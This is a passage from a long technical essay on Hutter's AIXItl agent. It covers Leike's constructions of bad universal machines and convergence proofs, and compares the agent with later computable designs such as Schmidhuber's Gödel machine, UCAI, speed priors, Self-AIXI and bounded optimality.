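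2. It follows, also within PA, that if any program satisfies VA, then $c$ never halts.
3. If PA proved VA($p$) for even one program, it would therefore prove that $c$ never halts, and so prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA cannot do this, so it has no proof of VA($p$) for any $p$.

The argument does not depend on program length, running time or proof length, so raising these three bounds cannot help. Even a program that always claims 0 fails. It never overstates its value on $U'$, but proving this requires showing that the machine will never replace the 0 with a 2.

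Leike calls this construction the Gödel prior, although it does not change any prior weights. Even if $U'$ also runs the environment programs, their lengths and outputs stay the same, so ξ and AIXI's behavior do not change. The construction harms only AIXItl, because AIXI does not need proofs.

### A stronger proof system

Leike fixes the proof system first and then builds a machine to defeat it. A designer who knows the machine can use a stronger system, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The stronger system proves that $c$ never halts and therefore that $U'$ always behaves like $U$. Adding this result to any proof of VA($p$) for $U$ gives a proof for $U'$.

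But the stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so another machine that looks for contradictions in the stronger system empties the list again. A further axiom solves the problem for that machine, but the resulting system has the same weakness, and this repeats without end. Leike notes that his theorem applies to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

Adding the axiom requires no more trust in PA than the designer already has, because anyone who relies on PA to select policy programs already assumes that it is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove VA($p$) for every program, including one that claims a value of a billion and acts at random. But AIXItl cannot add the axiom itself, because its setup phase uses only the axioms the designer supplied.

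### A fixed number of cycles

Leike's proof depends on the fact that Hutter's formula for VA($p$) covers every cycle $k$, with no upper limit. PA cannot prove that $U$ and $U'$ agree in all cycles, but Leike points out that it can prove they agree in any particular cycle. For cycle 1,000, for example, a proof can consist of the first 1,000 steps of $c$, which show that it has not halted.

An agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles can therefore avoid the problem by requiring valid claims only in cycles 1 to $m$. It loses nothing, because it makes no decisions after cycle $m$. This fix does not work for an agent that runs indefinitely and always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead, because it has no last cycle.

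The repair makes the proofs longer. The most direct proof writes out the first $m$ steps of $c$. Even at 10 bits per step, a lifetime of 1,000 cycles would add 10,000 bits to the proof. The setup phase would then take about $10^{3010}$ times as long.

A much shorter proof may exist for this $c$. Suppose $c$ tests all strings in order of length and spends at least one step on each. A contradiction such as 0 = 1 takes at least three characters, or 24 bits in ordinary text, and there are almost 17 million shorter strings. So $c$ cannot halt in its first 16 million steps, and the proof of this is hardly longer for a lifetime of a million cycles than for one of ten. But a machine could run $c$ for far more than $k$ steps in cycle $k$, or use a different program whose failure to halt is harder to prove, so no single figure for the extra length covers all such machines.

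### Are ordinary machines safe?

On an ordinary machine, the running-sum programs described earlier have proofs of VA, so the list is not empty if the bounds are large enough to admit one of them. The list would be empty for Leike's reason only if a designer chose a machine whose behaviour depends on a statement that the agent's own proof system can neither prove nor disprove. Leike writes that his bad machines "should be considered unnatural".

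It is harder to say in general what makes a machine natural. One could require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. The Gödel machine $U'$ does well on this test. It runs every program for $U$ without extra bits, and $U$ can run programs for $U'$ with a prefix that describes $U$ and the axioms of PA. The test also leaves open which machine should be the reference. Leike mentions that Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the weights Müller was looking for turned out not to exist.

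The choice of machine matters less for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, a different machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. But AIXItl's list of verified programs can be long on $U$ and empty on $U'$, even though both machines always give the same output. The strength of its optimality guarantee therefore depends on both the machine and the proof system. Leike calls the proof system "another point of failure", in addition to the choice of machine, which already affects AIXI.

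### Bad weights: the indifference and dogmatic priors

A badly chosen machine can also distort the weights in ξ, which AIXItl uses to judge its policy programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed two such machines for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Leike's thesis states that AIXItl has the same problems, but does not work out how they affect the vote.

The indifference prior gives every policy the same ξ-value if the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Suppose each action is a single bit. Every environment program for the new machine consists of $m$ extra bits followed by an ordinary environment program. Each extra bit determines whether the machine flips the agent's action in one cycle before passing it to the ordinary program. With a lifetime of one cycle, every ordinary program therefore appears in two equally weighted versions, and the left lever in one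 does what the right lever does in the other, so both levers have the same ξ-value. For longer lifetimes, each ordinary program appears in $2^m$ equally weighted versions. Whatever the agent does, each possible sequence of $m$ actions reaches the ordinary program in exactly one of them.

AIXItl's vote still has a winner under this prior, because some policy programs find more environment programs than others and can claim a higher value. But the winning action is no better under ξ than any other, since the claims measure only how much of the common value each program has established. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it depends on $m$ and has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. If the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

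The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, even a poor one. In the thesis version, each environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. The twins together receive $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, and the ordinary mixture keeps a small share ε. While the agent follows π, the twins and the originals make the same predictions, so no percept can change these shares. If receiving the maximum reward in every cycle has value 1, departing from π has value at most ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so exceeds ε.

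For example, π might predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, for an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep following π, because any departure seems to be worth at most 0.01. Learning does not help, because AIXI learns to predict only the results of actions it takes. Leike and Hutter proved that, for a finite lifetime, for each policy there is a machine on which it is the only optimal one. A finite lifetime allows only finitely many histories, so ε can be smaller than the value of π after each of them.

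In AIXItl, a policy program that immediately departs from π cannot validly claim more than ε on the same scale. A program that follows π can claim more, but only if it finds enough environment programs to justify the claim. With tight bounds, there may be no such program, and AIXItl may select one that departs from π instead. If the departure brings any reward, it rules out all the twins and leaves the agent with the ordinary mixture. The dogmatic prior is therefore guaranteed to control AIXItl only if some verified program that follows π can justify a claim above ε.

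Leike also gives upper limits on how many extra bits an ordinary program needs on each of the three machines:

| Machine | Extra bits | Effect on AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $m$ | the winning action is no better than any other by the standard of ξ |
| Dogmatic prior | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | follows π if a verified program justifies a claim above ε |
| Gödel prior | 0 | has no verified programs |

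For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits. This small change in program length can be enough to make AIXI follow a policy that does worse than random guessing, although Hutter thought that changing the machine had only a slight effect.

### Does AIXItl approach AIXI as the bounds grow?

Hutter expects the behaviour of AIXItl to converge to that of AIXI "in some sense" as $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ grow without limit. It does on ordinary machines, but not on the Gödel machine, where the list of verified programs stays empty for all bounds. Leike writes that AIXItl does not converge, unlike a simpler approximation that he prefers. He is right about the Gödel machine, but he does not limit his statement to it.

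Hutter's own argument for convergence has a gap. It relies on programs that spend a limited number of steps searching for the best policy. As explained earlier, such a program may fail to find its plan again in the next cycle, so the value it claims never exceeds the optimal ξ-value but can exceed the program's own ξ-value. VA is then false for that program, and a proof system that proves only true statements will not admit it.

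The following proof, which is not in Hutter's chapter, closes the gap by choosing different programs. It assumes a fixed lifetime, an ordinary machine and a proof system that proves only true statements about VA. There are finitely many possible histories, so a finite table with one action for each history can specify an optimal policy. Let $p$ be a program that contains this table, always follows it, and claims the running sum it reaches after $i$ steps. Because $p$ never changes its policy, VA($p$) can be proved in the same way as for any other fixed policy.

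As $i$ grows, the claim after each history approaches the optimal ξ-value, $V^*(h)$. Since there are finitely many histories, some $i$ brings all these claims within any chosen margin δ of the optimum. Once the three bounds are large enough to admit $p$, the highest claim in the vote, $W(h)$, satisfies

$$V^*(h)-\delta\;\le\;W(h)\;\le\;V^*(h)$$

after every history $h$. The first inequality holds because $p$ takes part in the vote. The second holds because no valid claim exceeds the program's own ξ-value, which cannot exceed the optimum.

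The program that wins the vote can be one other than $p$, but by VA its ξ-value is at least $V^*(h)-\delta$, so its action is the first step of a policy within δ of the optimum. If δ is smaller than the gap in value between the best and the next-best action after every history, only a best action can win. AIXItl then makes the same choices as AIXI, except perhaps when several actions are equally good. It may still switch programs in every cycle, but this no longer reduces its expected reward, because each winning program proposes a best action.

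This proof does not show how large the bounds have to be. No program can compute sufficient bounds for every lifetime $m$. If one could, AIXItl with those bounds would act optimally for every $m$, and Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do that. The bounds the proof uses are also enormous. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of ten cycles, there are 349,525 histories after which the agent has to act. A plain table of its actions takes one bit for each, which is more than 900 times the 378 bits the earlier estimate allowed for the whole observable universe.

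Leike instead uses an infinite horizon, with later rewards counting for less. This allows infinitely many histories, and no finite bounds are enough for all of them, because AIXItl with fixed bounds is a computable policy and no computable policy is optimal. The proof still works for any single history, using a table that covers enough future cycles for the remaining rewards to be negligible. As the bounds grow, AIXItl eventually chooses only best actions after that history.

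Leike's preferred approximation also converges separately for each history, to an action within a chosen margin of the best, and it doesn't indicate when it has reached such an action. Its advantage is that it needs no proofs, so it also converges on the Gödel machine.

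## What other computable designs answer its faults?

Later designs drop AIXItl's proof search, let the agent improve that search, replace the uncomputable ξ-value with a computable substitute, or reduce the computation needed for planning. None of them keeps AIXItl's guarantee of doing at least as well as every verified program within fixed limits on time and length.

### Acting without proofs

Leike holds that an ideal agent is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approximate it. He therefore asks for an anytime algorithm, whose guesses eventually settle on a right answer. AIXI has none because of ties between actions. But Leike and Hutter proved that one exists for an agent that accepts any action within a margin ε of the best, even with an infinite horizon. One way to build it, with values scaled so that constant maximum reward counts as 1, is as follows:

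1. Ignore all rewards so far in the future that, after discounting, they can add only a small fraction of ε. This leaves a finite tree of possible actions and percepts.
2. Run all environment programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight behind each branch. The probability of a percept is the ratio of two such totals. It can go up or down, but it settles in the end.
3. Work back from the ends of the tree to estimate the value of each action now, and repeat this as the totals change.
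4. Keep the current choice of action unless the estimate for another is higher by more than ε/2.

The last step deals with the ties. If two actions are both worth 0.6, their estimates might swap between 0.601 and 0.599 forever, but with ε = 0.1 the agent stays with its first choice because the difference never reaches 0.05. Once all estimates are close to their final values, each further change of action improves the actual value by at least ε/4, so only finitely many changes can follow.

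An agent with $t$ steps per cycle would stop the algorithm after $t$ steps and take the action that is its current guess. It would need no setup phase and no proofs. But that action may be worse than the one chosen by a very simple program that runs in the same time, whereas AIXItl does at least as well as any verified program claims it will do.

The cut-off algorithm also has to search the huge tree of possible futures that Hutter wanted to avoid. But AIXItl's guarantee covers only the values that programs claim for themselves, and it takes effect only after a setup phase that nobody can complete. The cut-off algorithm also defines a computable agent that approaches AIXI, and its definition is much simpler.

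Neither design fixes the excessive caution that a badly chosen universal machine can produce, as with the dogmatic prior. To address this, Leike uses BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that explores for a whole planning horizon whenever it expects to learn enough. Leike gives a version with an anytime algorithm. Under suitable discounting, the average gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in its class, whatever positive weights the environments started with. But an agent with this property has to try everything, including traps it can never leave, because one of them might contain high rewards.

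### Letting the agent rewrite its proof search

AIXItl's proof search tests every string in turn and never gets better at finding proofs. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which is unrelated to the universal machine behind Leike's Gödel prior, can replace all of its own software, including its proof search. It starts with any policy for acting in its environment, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The searcher looks for new code, called *switchprog*, and a proof that running it is worthwhile.

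The statement to be proved is the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the content of the machine's storage at time $t_1$, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment. The function $u$ is typically the expected reward from $t_1$ until the end of the machine's life. Setting the switchbit to 1 hands control to *switchprog*, and leaving it at 0 keeps the present software running. So the theorem is that switching at $t_1$ brings more expected reward than not switching. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because the machine needs a few steps to check the result and act on it.

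The right-hand side of this comparison includes the value of possibly finding a better *switchprog* later, because the present software continues searching if it is kept. A switch that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, but the term covers only the choice between switching and waiting. It doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance, and a machine that never finds a proof keeps its initial policy.

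The searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of going through proofs one by one. Their instructions can add only axioms, correctly derived theorems and observations of the machine's own storage, so every line is valid as soon as it appears. As in Levin search, the machine divides its time among the techniques in proportion to their probability, which might halve with each extra bit of length.

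The gain is large when a long proof has a regular structure. AIXItl has to search about $2^{10{,}000}$ strings to find a 10,000-bit proof that writes out 1,000 steps of a computation, as in the repair for fixed lifetimes. If a 200-bit loop can print the same proof, a search over techniques has to go through only about $2^{200}$ programs, though it must also run the right one long enough to finish. AIXItl's setup phase could also search over techniques, with limits on their length and running time in place of $l_P$.

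Schmidhuber mainly objects that the fixed searchers in AIXItl and Hutter search will always suffer from constant slowdowns, "typically $\gg 10^{1000}$", which O notation hides. This figure is not an exaggeration for AIXItl's setup phase, where it corresponds to proofs of about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters. He adds that Hutter search wastes time proving a program correct for all inputs when the user may need the answer for only one.

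He also suggests using AIXItl as the Gödel machine's first policy. Suppose the environment gives a reward each time the agent presses a lever. AIXItl would get no reward until its setup phase ended. This delay disappears in O notation, but it counts in the Gödel machine because $u$ measures reward over the machine's actual lifetime, which includes the time it spends computing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the setup phase and start pressing the lever.

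But the Gödel machine's first searcher also has a large constant. It takes about $1/P$ times as long to finish running a proof technique of probability $P$ as the technique would take alone, which for a 300-bit technique is a factor of $10^{90}$. Schmidhuber replies that a first improvement may be easy to prove. For example, the machine can prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher is worth the few steps the change takes, without calculating its expected reward. It is unknown whether a series of such small improvements would ever lead to a drastic one.

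As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine is also limited to improvements whose value it can prove. It must ignore an improvement if its axioms are too weak for the proof or if it runs out of time or storage. For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later self-changes that the present one makes possible. But if the machine replaces its proof searcher, and the new searcher's value depends on its later proofs being true, the machine must prove from the old axioms that they will be true. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot do this in general for a searcher that uses the same axioms. AIXItl's self-checking programs face the same obstacle.

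The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, rewrites itself as the Gödel machine does, but without requiring proofs. It is a coding agent, built on a fixed language model, that edits its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions that it can modify later. Its success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

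Schmidhuber had earlier tested self-changes with a "success-story algorithm", which undid any change not followed by faster reward. He turned to proofs partly because an agent with a single life cannot try out every behaviour, since fully testing even one might take its whole life. A coding agent avoids this problem because it can attempt the same tasks again with each version. But its test results are evidence only about the tasks tested, while a proof of the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, as far as the axioms describe it correctly.

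### Making the values computable

AIXItl needs proofs because no computer can calculate the ξ-value of a policy program. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes this obstacle with an agent called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). UCAI considers only environment programs written in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus, but it sets no limit on their length or running time.

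When every program finishes, the agent can run each one and see whether it reproduces the history. It also knows the total weight of the programs it has not yet run, so it can limit how far its estimates may still move, which an agent using ξ can never do. If two actions have running totals of 0.62 and 0.55, and the remaining programs can add at most 0.05 to either, the first action is better.

Katayama's first theorem is that a computer can calculate the value of every action to any precision in this way. The proof needs an unusual way of writing numbers. Suppose the agent adds 0.010101… and 0.001010… in binary. The sum is exactly one half if both patterns continue, but a tiny change far along either number can decide whether the sum's first digit after the point should be 0 or 1, so a computer might wait forever before writing it. Katayama therefore allows the digits −1, 0 and 1. The computer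 can then write a 1 immediately and, if the sum turns out to be smaller, correct it with a later −1 instead of changing the 1.

Choosing the best action is still a problem when two actions have exactly equal values, because no finite number of digits can establish that they are equal. Katayama's second theorem breaks such ties by changing the weight of each environment program by a small random amount, and he suggests a relative change of at most $2^{-64}$. With probability 1, no two actions then have the same value, and the agent always reaches a decision. But if only the random part separates two actions, the agent has to calculate both values to at least 64 binary digits. Under a deadline, UCAI would choose at random among the actions whose values it cannot yet tell apart.

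Neither theorem compares UCAI with AIXItl. In the title, "more powerful" refers to covering a wider range of environments. Katayama, like LessWrong's wiki, takes AIXItl to be the bounded mixture that Hutter dropped. UCAI does cover more environments than that mixture, because a typed lambda calculus can simulate a Turing machine with any time limit. But it doesn't cover more than AIXItl itself, whose ξ-values take every computable environment into account.

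UCAI's models do not include every computable environment. If a pseudo-random generator supplies the random digits, UCAI is a computable policy. An environment that rewards only departures from this policy cannot be among UCAI's models, by the same argument that ruled out a computable AIXI. Katayama considers the restriction harmless because a realistic environment has to finish its response within each cycle anyway, and it can still spread a longer computation over many cycles.

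He expects UCAI to save time by skipping long environment programs when the short ones already determine the choice. But it still has to simulate its environments along many possible futures in every cycle. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that it has the same problem with computation time as AIXItl.

### Penalising slow environments

Speed priors keep the universal machine but give less weight to environments that take longer to compute. Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the first one because he thought Solomonoff's method, which ignores computing time and memory, assumed too little about how the data arise. He also found earlier priors based on fixed time limits arbitrary.

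*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analysed Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, and a new one, $S_{Kt}$. If a program of $\ell$ bits takes $T$ steps to print the data, its weight is $2^{-\ell}/T$ in $S_{Kt}$ and roughly $2^{-2\ell}/T$ in $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a weight of about one in a thousand in Solomonoff's mixture, one in a million in $S_{Kt}$, and one in a billion in $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

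The results are about predicting a sequence of $n$ bits. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a fixed sequence that a program computes in polynomial time | at most proportional to $\log n$ | at most proportional to $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on random data whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | no useful bound known | at most proportional to $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
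| Time to approximate the prior for any data | at most exponential, but not polynomial | at most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
| The same for a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |

The extra loss is relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Since $\sqrt{n\log n}$ grows more slowly than $n$, the extra loss per prediction tends to zero.

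The proof that neither prior is computable in polynomial time is by contradiction. Suppose a program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time. Another program could then generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor would be wrong every time, which contradicts the table's bound of about $\log n$ errors on such a sequence.

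Both priors are computable because slow programs contribute so little to them. In $S_{Kt}$, all the data that no program can print within a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million. But the upper bounds on computation time are impractically large. For 100 bits of arbitrary data, the bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is about $2^{200}$, or $10^{60}$, steps, ignoring smaller factors. For $S_{Kt}$, the bound exceeds $10^{300}$ steps with only ten bits.

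Filan and colleagues contrast their prior, $S_{Kt}$, with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk. Vovk's method runs in polynomial time, but the user must fix the complexity of the admissible models in advance, and the method can fail on anything more complex. $S_{Kt}$ has no such cut-off because it instead applies a penalty that grows with running time. Hutter's bounded mixture also has hard limits, so it differs from $S_{Kt}$ in much the same way.

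The paper does not define an agent. If AIXItl used a speed prior in place of ξ, a computer could in principle calculate a policy program's value over a fixed lifetime, and the agent would no longer need proofs of VA. Like UCAI, it would still have the problem of needing too much computation. It would also prefer fast explanations to shorter but slower ones. In Hutter's π example, the short, slow program would lose much of its weight, which would lower the value a policy program could claim.

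Schmidhuber does bring the prior into an acting system, as a possible axiom for the Gödel machine. In his example, a robot needs a litre of petrol an hour, has to find hidden depots, and earns reward for staying alive. Under the axiom, environments that are hard to compute are unlikely, which permits computable, nearly optimal predictions. He offers this only as an illustration and gives no algorithm or bound for the robot's behaviour.

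### Predicting the agent's own actions

AIXI finds its next action by searching through all possible plans, and then does the work again in the next cycle. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent that learns from its own past choices instead. Their Self-AIXI has a second mixture, ζ, over policies as well as the usual mixture ξ over environments. A policy gains weight in ζ if it predicted the actions that the agent really took. In the notation used for AIXItl, the agent chooses

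$$\arg\max_a\;\sum_p \omega(p\mid h)\;Q^{p\xi}(h,a)$$

where $\omega(p\mid h)$ is the weight of policy $p$ after the history $h$, and $Q^{p\xi}(h,a)$ is the ξ-value of taking action $a$ now and following $p$ afterwards. The agent maximises only over its next action. For everything after that, it assumes it will behave as ζ predicts.

The farm example illustrates this if waiting also brings an immediate reward of 2. Waiting and then selling is then worth 3 in total, sowing and then harvesting 10, and sowing and then selling 1. Suppose the agent knows all this, faces the same task repeatedly, and counts only the current round's rewards. AIXI would sow at once, because it assumes that it will also choose the best action in the second cycle.

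If Self-AIXI gives itself a 30 per cent chance of harvesting after it has sown, sowing is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. This is more than 3, so it sows. In the second cycle it compares 10 with 1 and harvests. This raises the weight of the policies that sow and harvest, so the agent now predicts that it is more likely to harvest after sowing, and sowing looks better still in the next round.

Self-AIXI avoids AIXItl's mistake of sowing and then selling because it uses full ξ-values in both cycles and accounts for its own later behaviour. But it can make the mistake of waiting when it should sow. If it predicts only a 10 per cent chance that it will harvest after sowing, it values sowing at 1.9 and waits. It then learns nothing about what it would have done after sowing, so it may wait in every round.

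Catt and colleagues prove that the difference in ξ-value between AIXI and Self-AIXI tends to zero in expectation, under a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, the agent's predicted behaviour after actions it does not take must not be much further from optimal than its behaviour after actions it takes. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition for all but some exotic classes of environments. The farm's environment is simple and fully known, which suggests that the initial weights of the policies matter as well. The proof also requires Self-AIXI itself to belong to the class of policies that ζ is a mixture over, and Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes satisfy this.

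They also tested computable approximations of both agents, using the same kind of efficient predictor and estimating values by sampling. The self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two. This supports the idea that stored predictions can replace some planning, but it is little evidence for or against the theorem, which concerns the exact agents in the long run.

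Self-AIXI is no more computable than AIXI if its environments include all computable ones. Restricting them to a class like Vovk's would make ξ computable but give up universality. Even then, the obvious way to calculate the sum over policies is to evaluate every policy in the class, much as AIXItl runs every verified program. Catt and colleagues hope for shortcuts, and suggest using large language models to predict both the environment and the agent's actions. They concede that the guarantees no longer hold when such a black box replaces ζ.

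## Does AIXItl tell us anything about building agents?

AIXItl shows that blind search would be enough to produce a good agent if a short program with a suitable proof exists. But it gives a builder almost no help in finding that program on a real computer.

### Hutter's case

Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. A computer could easily play perfect chess by searching the whole game, because the rules define the problem completely. But driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because it is difficult to specify exactly what a program for these tasks should compute. In his view, AI first needed a definition of its problem, and he offers AIXI as one.

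If some program within the bounds acts intelligently and can justify its actions with valid claims, then AIXItl is an explicit program that does so too. Hutter concludes from this that only questions of computation remain, but he concedes that the problem seems merely to have moved to another level.

Mathematics has long had a similar reduction. A computer can find a proof of any provable theorem by checking all strings in order of length, though this has not replaced mathematicians. The search works because a computer can recognise a proof. Intelligent behaviour had no such test. AIXItl supplies a partial one, which is the most substantial part of its reduction. A high valid claim shows that a policy program has a high ξ-value, but a low claim does not show that a program is bad.

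### Borrowed competence

Every action AIXItl takes is computed by one of its candidate policy programs. Someone who already has a good policy program can therefore run it alone, in $t$ steps per cycle instead of up to $2^l\cdot t$. Without such a program, all they learn from AIXItl is that one may be among the $2^l$ candidates. The optimality theorem does not establish whether a good program of a given length exists, and it would hold even if every program within the bounds were useless.

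*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of mailing-list messages on Hutter's website, contains two opposite reactions to how much computation AIXItl needs. One writer finds the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", because AIXItl has to try every other program before it gets to the best one. Another expects the exponent to be small enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon.

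The second writer's exponent would have to be very small. With a million steps per policy program, the LineShine supercomputer could run about $2^{41}$ programs per second. At one decision per second, an intelligent policy program would have to fit into 41 bits, or about five characters. At one decision per year, it could be 65 bits long. A cleverer search might skip nearly all the candidates, but the cleverness would then be in the search method, which AIXItl does not provide.

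### A one-line program that AIXItl may overlook

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a game played in rounds. In each round, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses either button 0, which pays nothing, or button 1, which pays a dollar. The agent then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA-512 hash is $h$. Computing $h$ from $s$ is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to compute $s$ from $h$. A trivial program that ignores both strings and always presses 1 gets every dollar.

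AIXItl chooses actions by the values that policy programs claim, and those values depend on environment programs that reproduce all the strings so far. The shortest such environment programs store only $s$ for each past round and compute $h$ from it, which takes 256 bits per round instead of 768. In the current round, the agent has seen $h$ but not yet $s$. A policy program that cannot find $s$ needs an environment program that stores the latest $h$ bit by bit, treating this round as an exception.

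This weakens what the agent has learned about the buttons. Once an environment program treats a round as an exception, it needs only a few more bits to make button 0 give reward in that round, and with an unlucky choice of universal machine it may need fewer. The difference is about the same after ten rounds as after ten thousand, so further experience adds little to the case for button 1.

The post's title is still too strong for Hutter's AIXItl. If $l$ is large enough, there is a policy program for every possible $s$, just as there was one for every possible factor in the decryption task. The program that contains the right string confirms it by computing SHA-512, needs no exception, and can claim about $2^{256}$ times as much as a program that stores $h$. If $l$ is too small even for a SHA-512 routine, the policy programs cannot exploit the link between the strings, so all rounds look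 alike and the agent can learn the rule in the usual way. The game is dangerous only when $l$ is between these sizes, where a policy program has room for the routine but not for another 256 bits.

Above that range, AIXItl may have to run about $10^{77}$ programs, one for each possible $s$, to press the same button as the one-line program.

### The best program for a given machine

A builder has a particular machine and wants the best program for it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this the standard for a rational agent. Let $L_M$ be the finite set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and let $V(p,M,E)$ be the performance of $M$ in the environment $E$ when it runs $p$. A program $p^*$ is bounded-optimal if

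$$V(p^*,M,E)\;\ge\;V(p,M,E)\quad\text{for every } p\in L_M$$

Computing time matters because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail sorter. Suppose the sorter has one second per letter. A program that reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly in 0.8 seconds is better than one that reads 99 per cent correctly in three seconds, because the slower program never finishes in time.

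They contrast this standard with two others. A "calculatively rational" program eventually returns the action that was right when it started to deliberate. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. A program with "metalevel rationality" chooses the best computation to perform before each decision. Choosing that computation also takes time, and is often harder than the decision itself.

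AIXItl has a similar fault. Hutter limits each policy program to $t$ steps, but allows the agent $2^l\cdot t$ steps to compare them all. On a machine that can do $10^{12}$ steps per cycle, an ordinary program can use every step and be as long as the memory allows. AIXItl must divide those steps among many programs, for example all programs of up to 20 bits with a million steps each, or all programs of up to 30 bits with a thousand steps each. Its guarantee covers only the small set of programs within those limits. To be bounded-optimal, it would have to do at least as well as every longer program that the machine could run instead, and the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

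### What the asymptotic version allows

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $p$ meets it if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V(p,\,kM,\,E_n)\;\ge\;V(p',\,M,\,E_n)\quad\text{for every } p'\in L_M \text{ and every } n>n_0$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, and $E_n$ is an environment of complexity $n$. The program may need a faster machine than other programs do, but $k$ must not grow with $n$.

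This standard lets us construct programs that cope with any deadline. One way is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 step, then the best for 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the latest answer. A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for the time spent on the earlier runs. If the original machine can do 100 steps before the deadline, the faster one can do 400. It completes the runs up to 128 steps, which take 255 steps in total, so its latest answer comes from the best program for 128 steps. Hutter search uses the same doubling when it runs its current best program.

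The factor $2^l$ alone does not stop AIXItl from meeting the asymptotic standard, because it is constant for any fixed $l$. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the standard would allow AIXItl a machine about $10^{301}$ times as fast. This is a weakness of the standard, which ignores the size of constants just as O notation does.

But $V$ measures what the agent achieves in its environment, and extra speed does not turn AIXItl's guarantee about claims into one about rewards.

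Bounded optimality requires the designer to specify the environment, and AIXItl is meant for designers who cannot do that. One could combine the two ideas by looking for the program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle that has the highest ξ-value at the start. There are finitely many candidates, so a best one exists, and it would run without a vote or a proof search. But no general method can find it for all bounds and lifetimes. With bounds large enough for a table of actions, such a method would produce an optimal policy for every lifetime, which Leike and Hutter proved impossible.

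Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs only for a simple class of machines. They also expect that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". AIXItl is elegant and illuminating, but a builder might give up some of both for a program that is practical to run.

### An agent outside its environment

In Hutter's model, the policy program and the environment program are separate machines that exchange only actions and percepts. Neither can read or change the other's work tape. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* objects that a real AIXItl would be a physical object, so its surroundings could affect it in ways other than through percepts.

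The objection applies differently to AIXItl than to AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments but is uncomputable, so, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. AIXItl is computable, so a computable world can contain it, and ξ gives some weight to such worlds. But a policy program has only $t$ steps per cycle, far too few to simulate an agent that needs up to $2^l\cdot t$, so the program could predict AIXItl's behaviour only by finding a faster method than simulation.

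Suppose the computer that runs AIXItl can overheat. If the heat makes a robot arm turn left whenever the agent chooses right, an environment program can describe the fault, and the agent can learn about it from experience. If the heat changes bits on a policy program's work tape, the model cannot represent the change, because both the ξ-value and the proof of VA assume that the policy program runs as written. The damaged program might output a value estimate of a million, and AIXItl would then take that program's action, because it checks proofs only in the setup phase.

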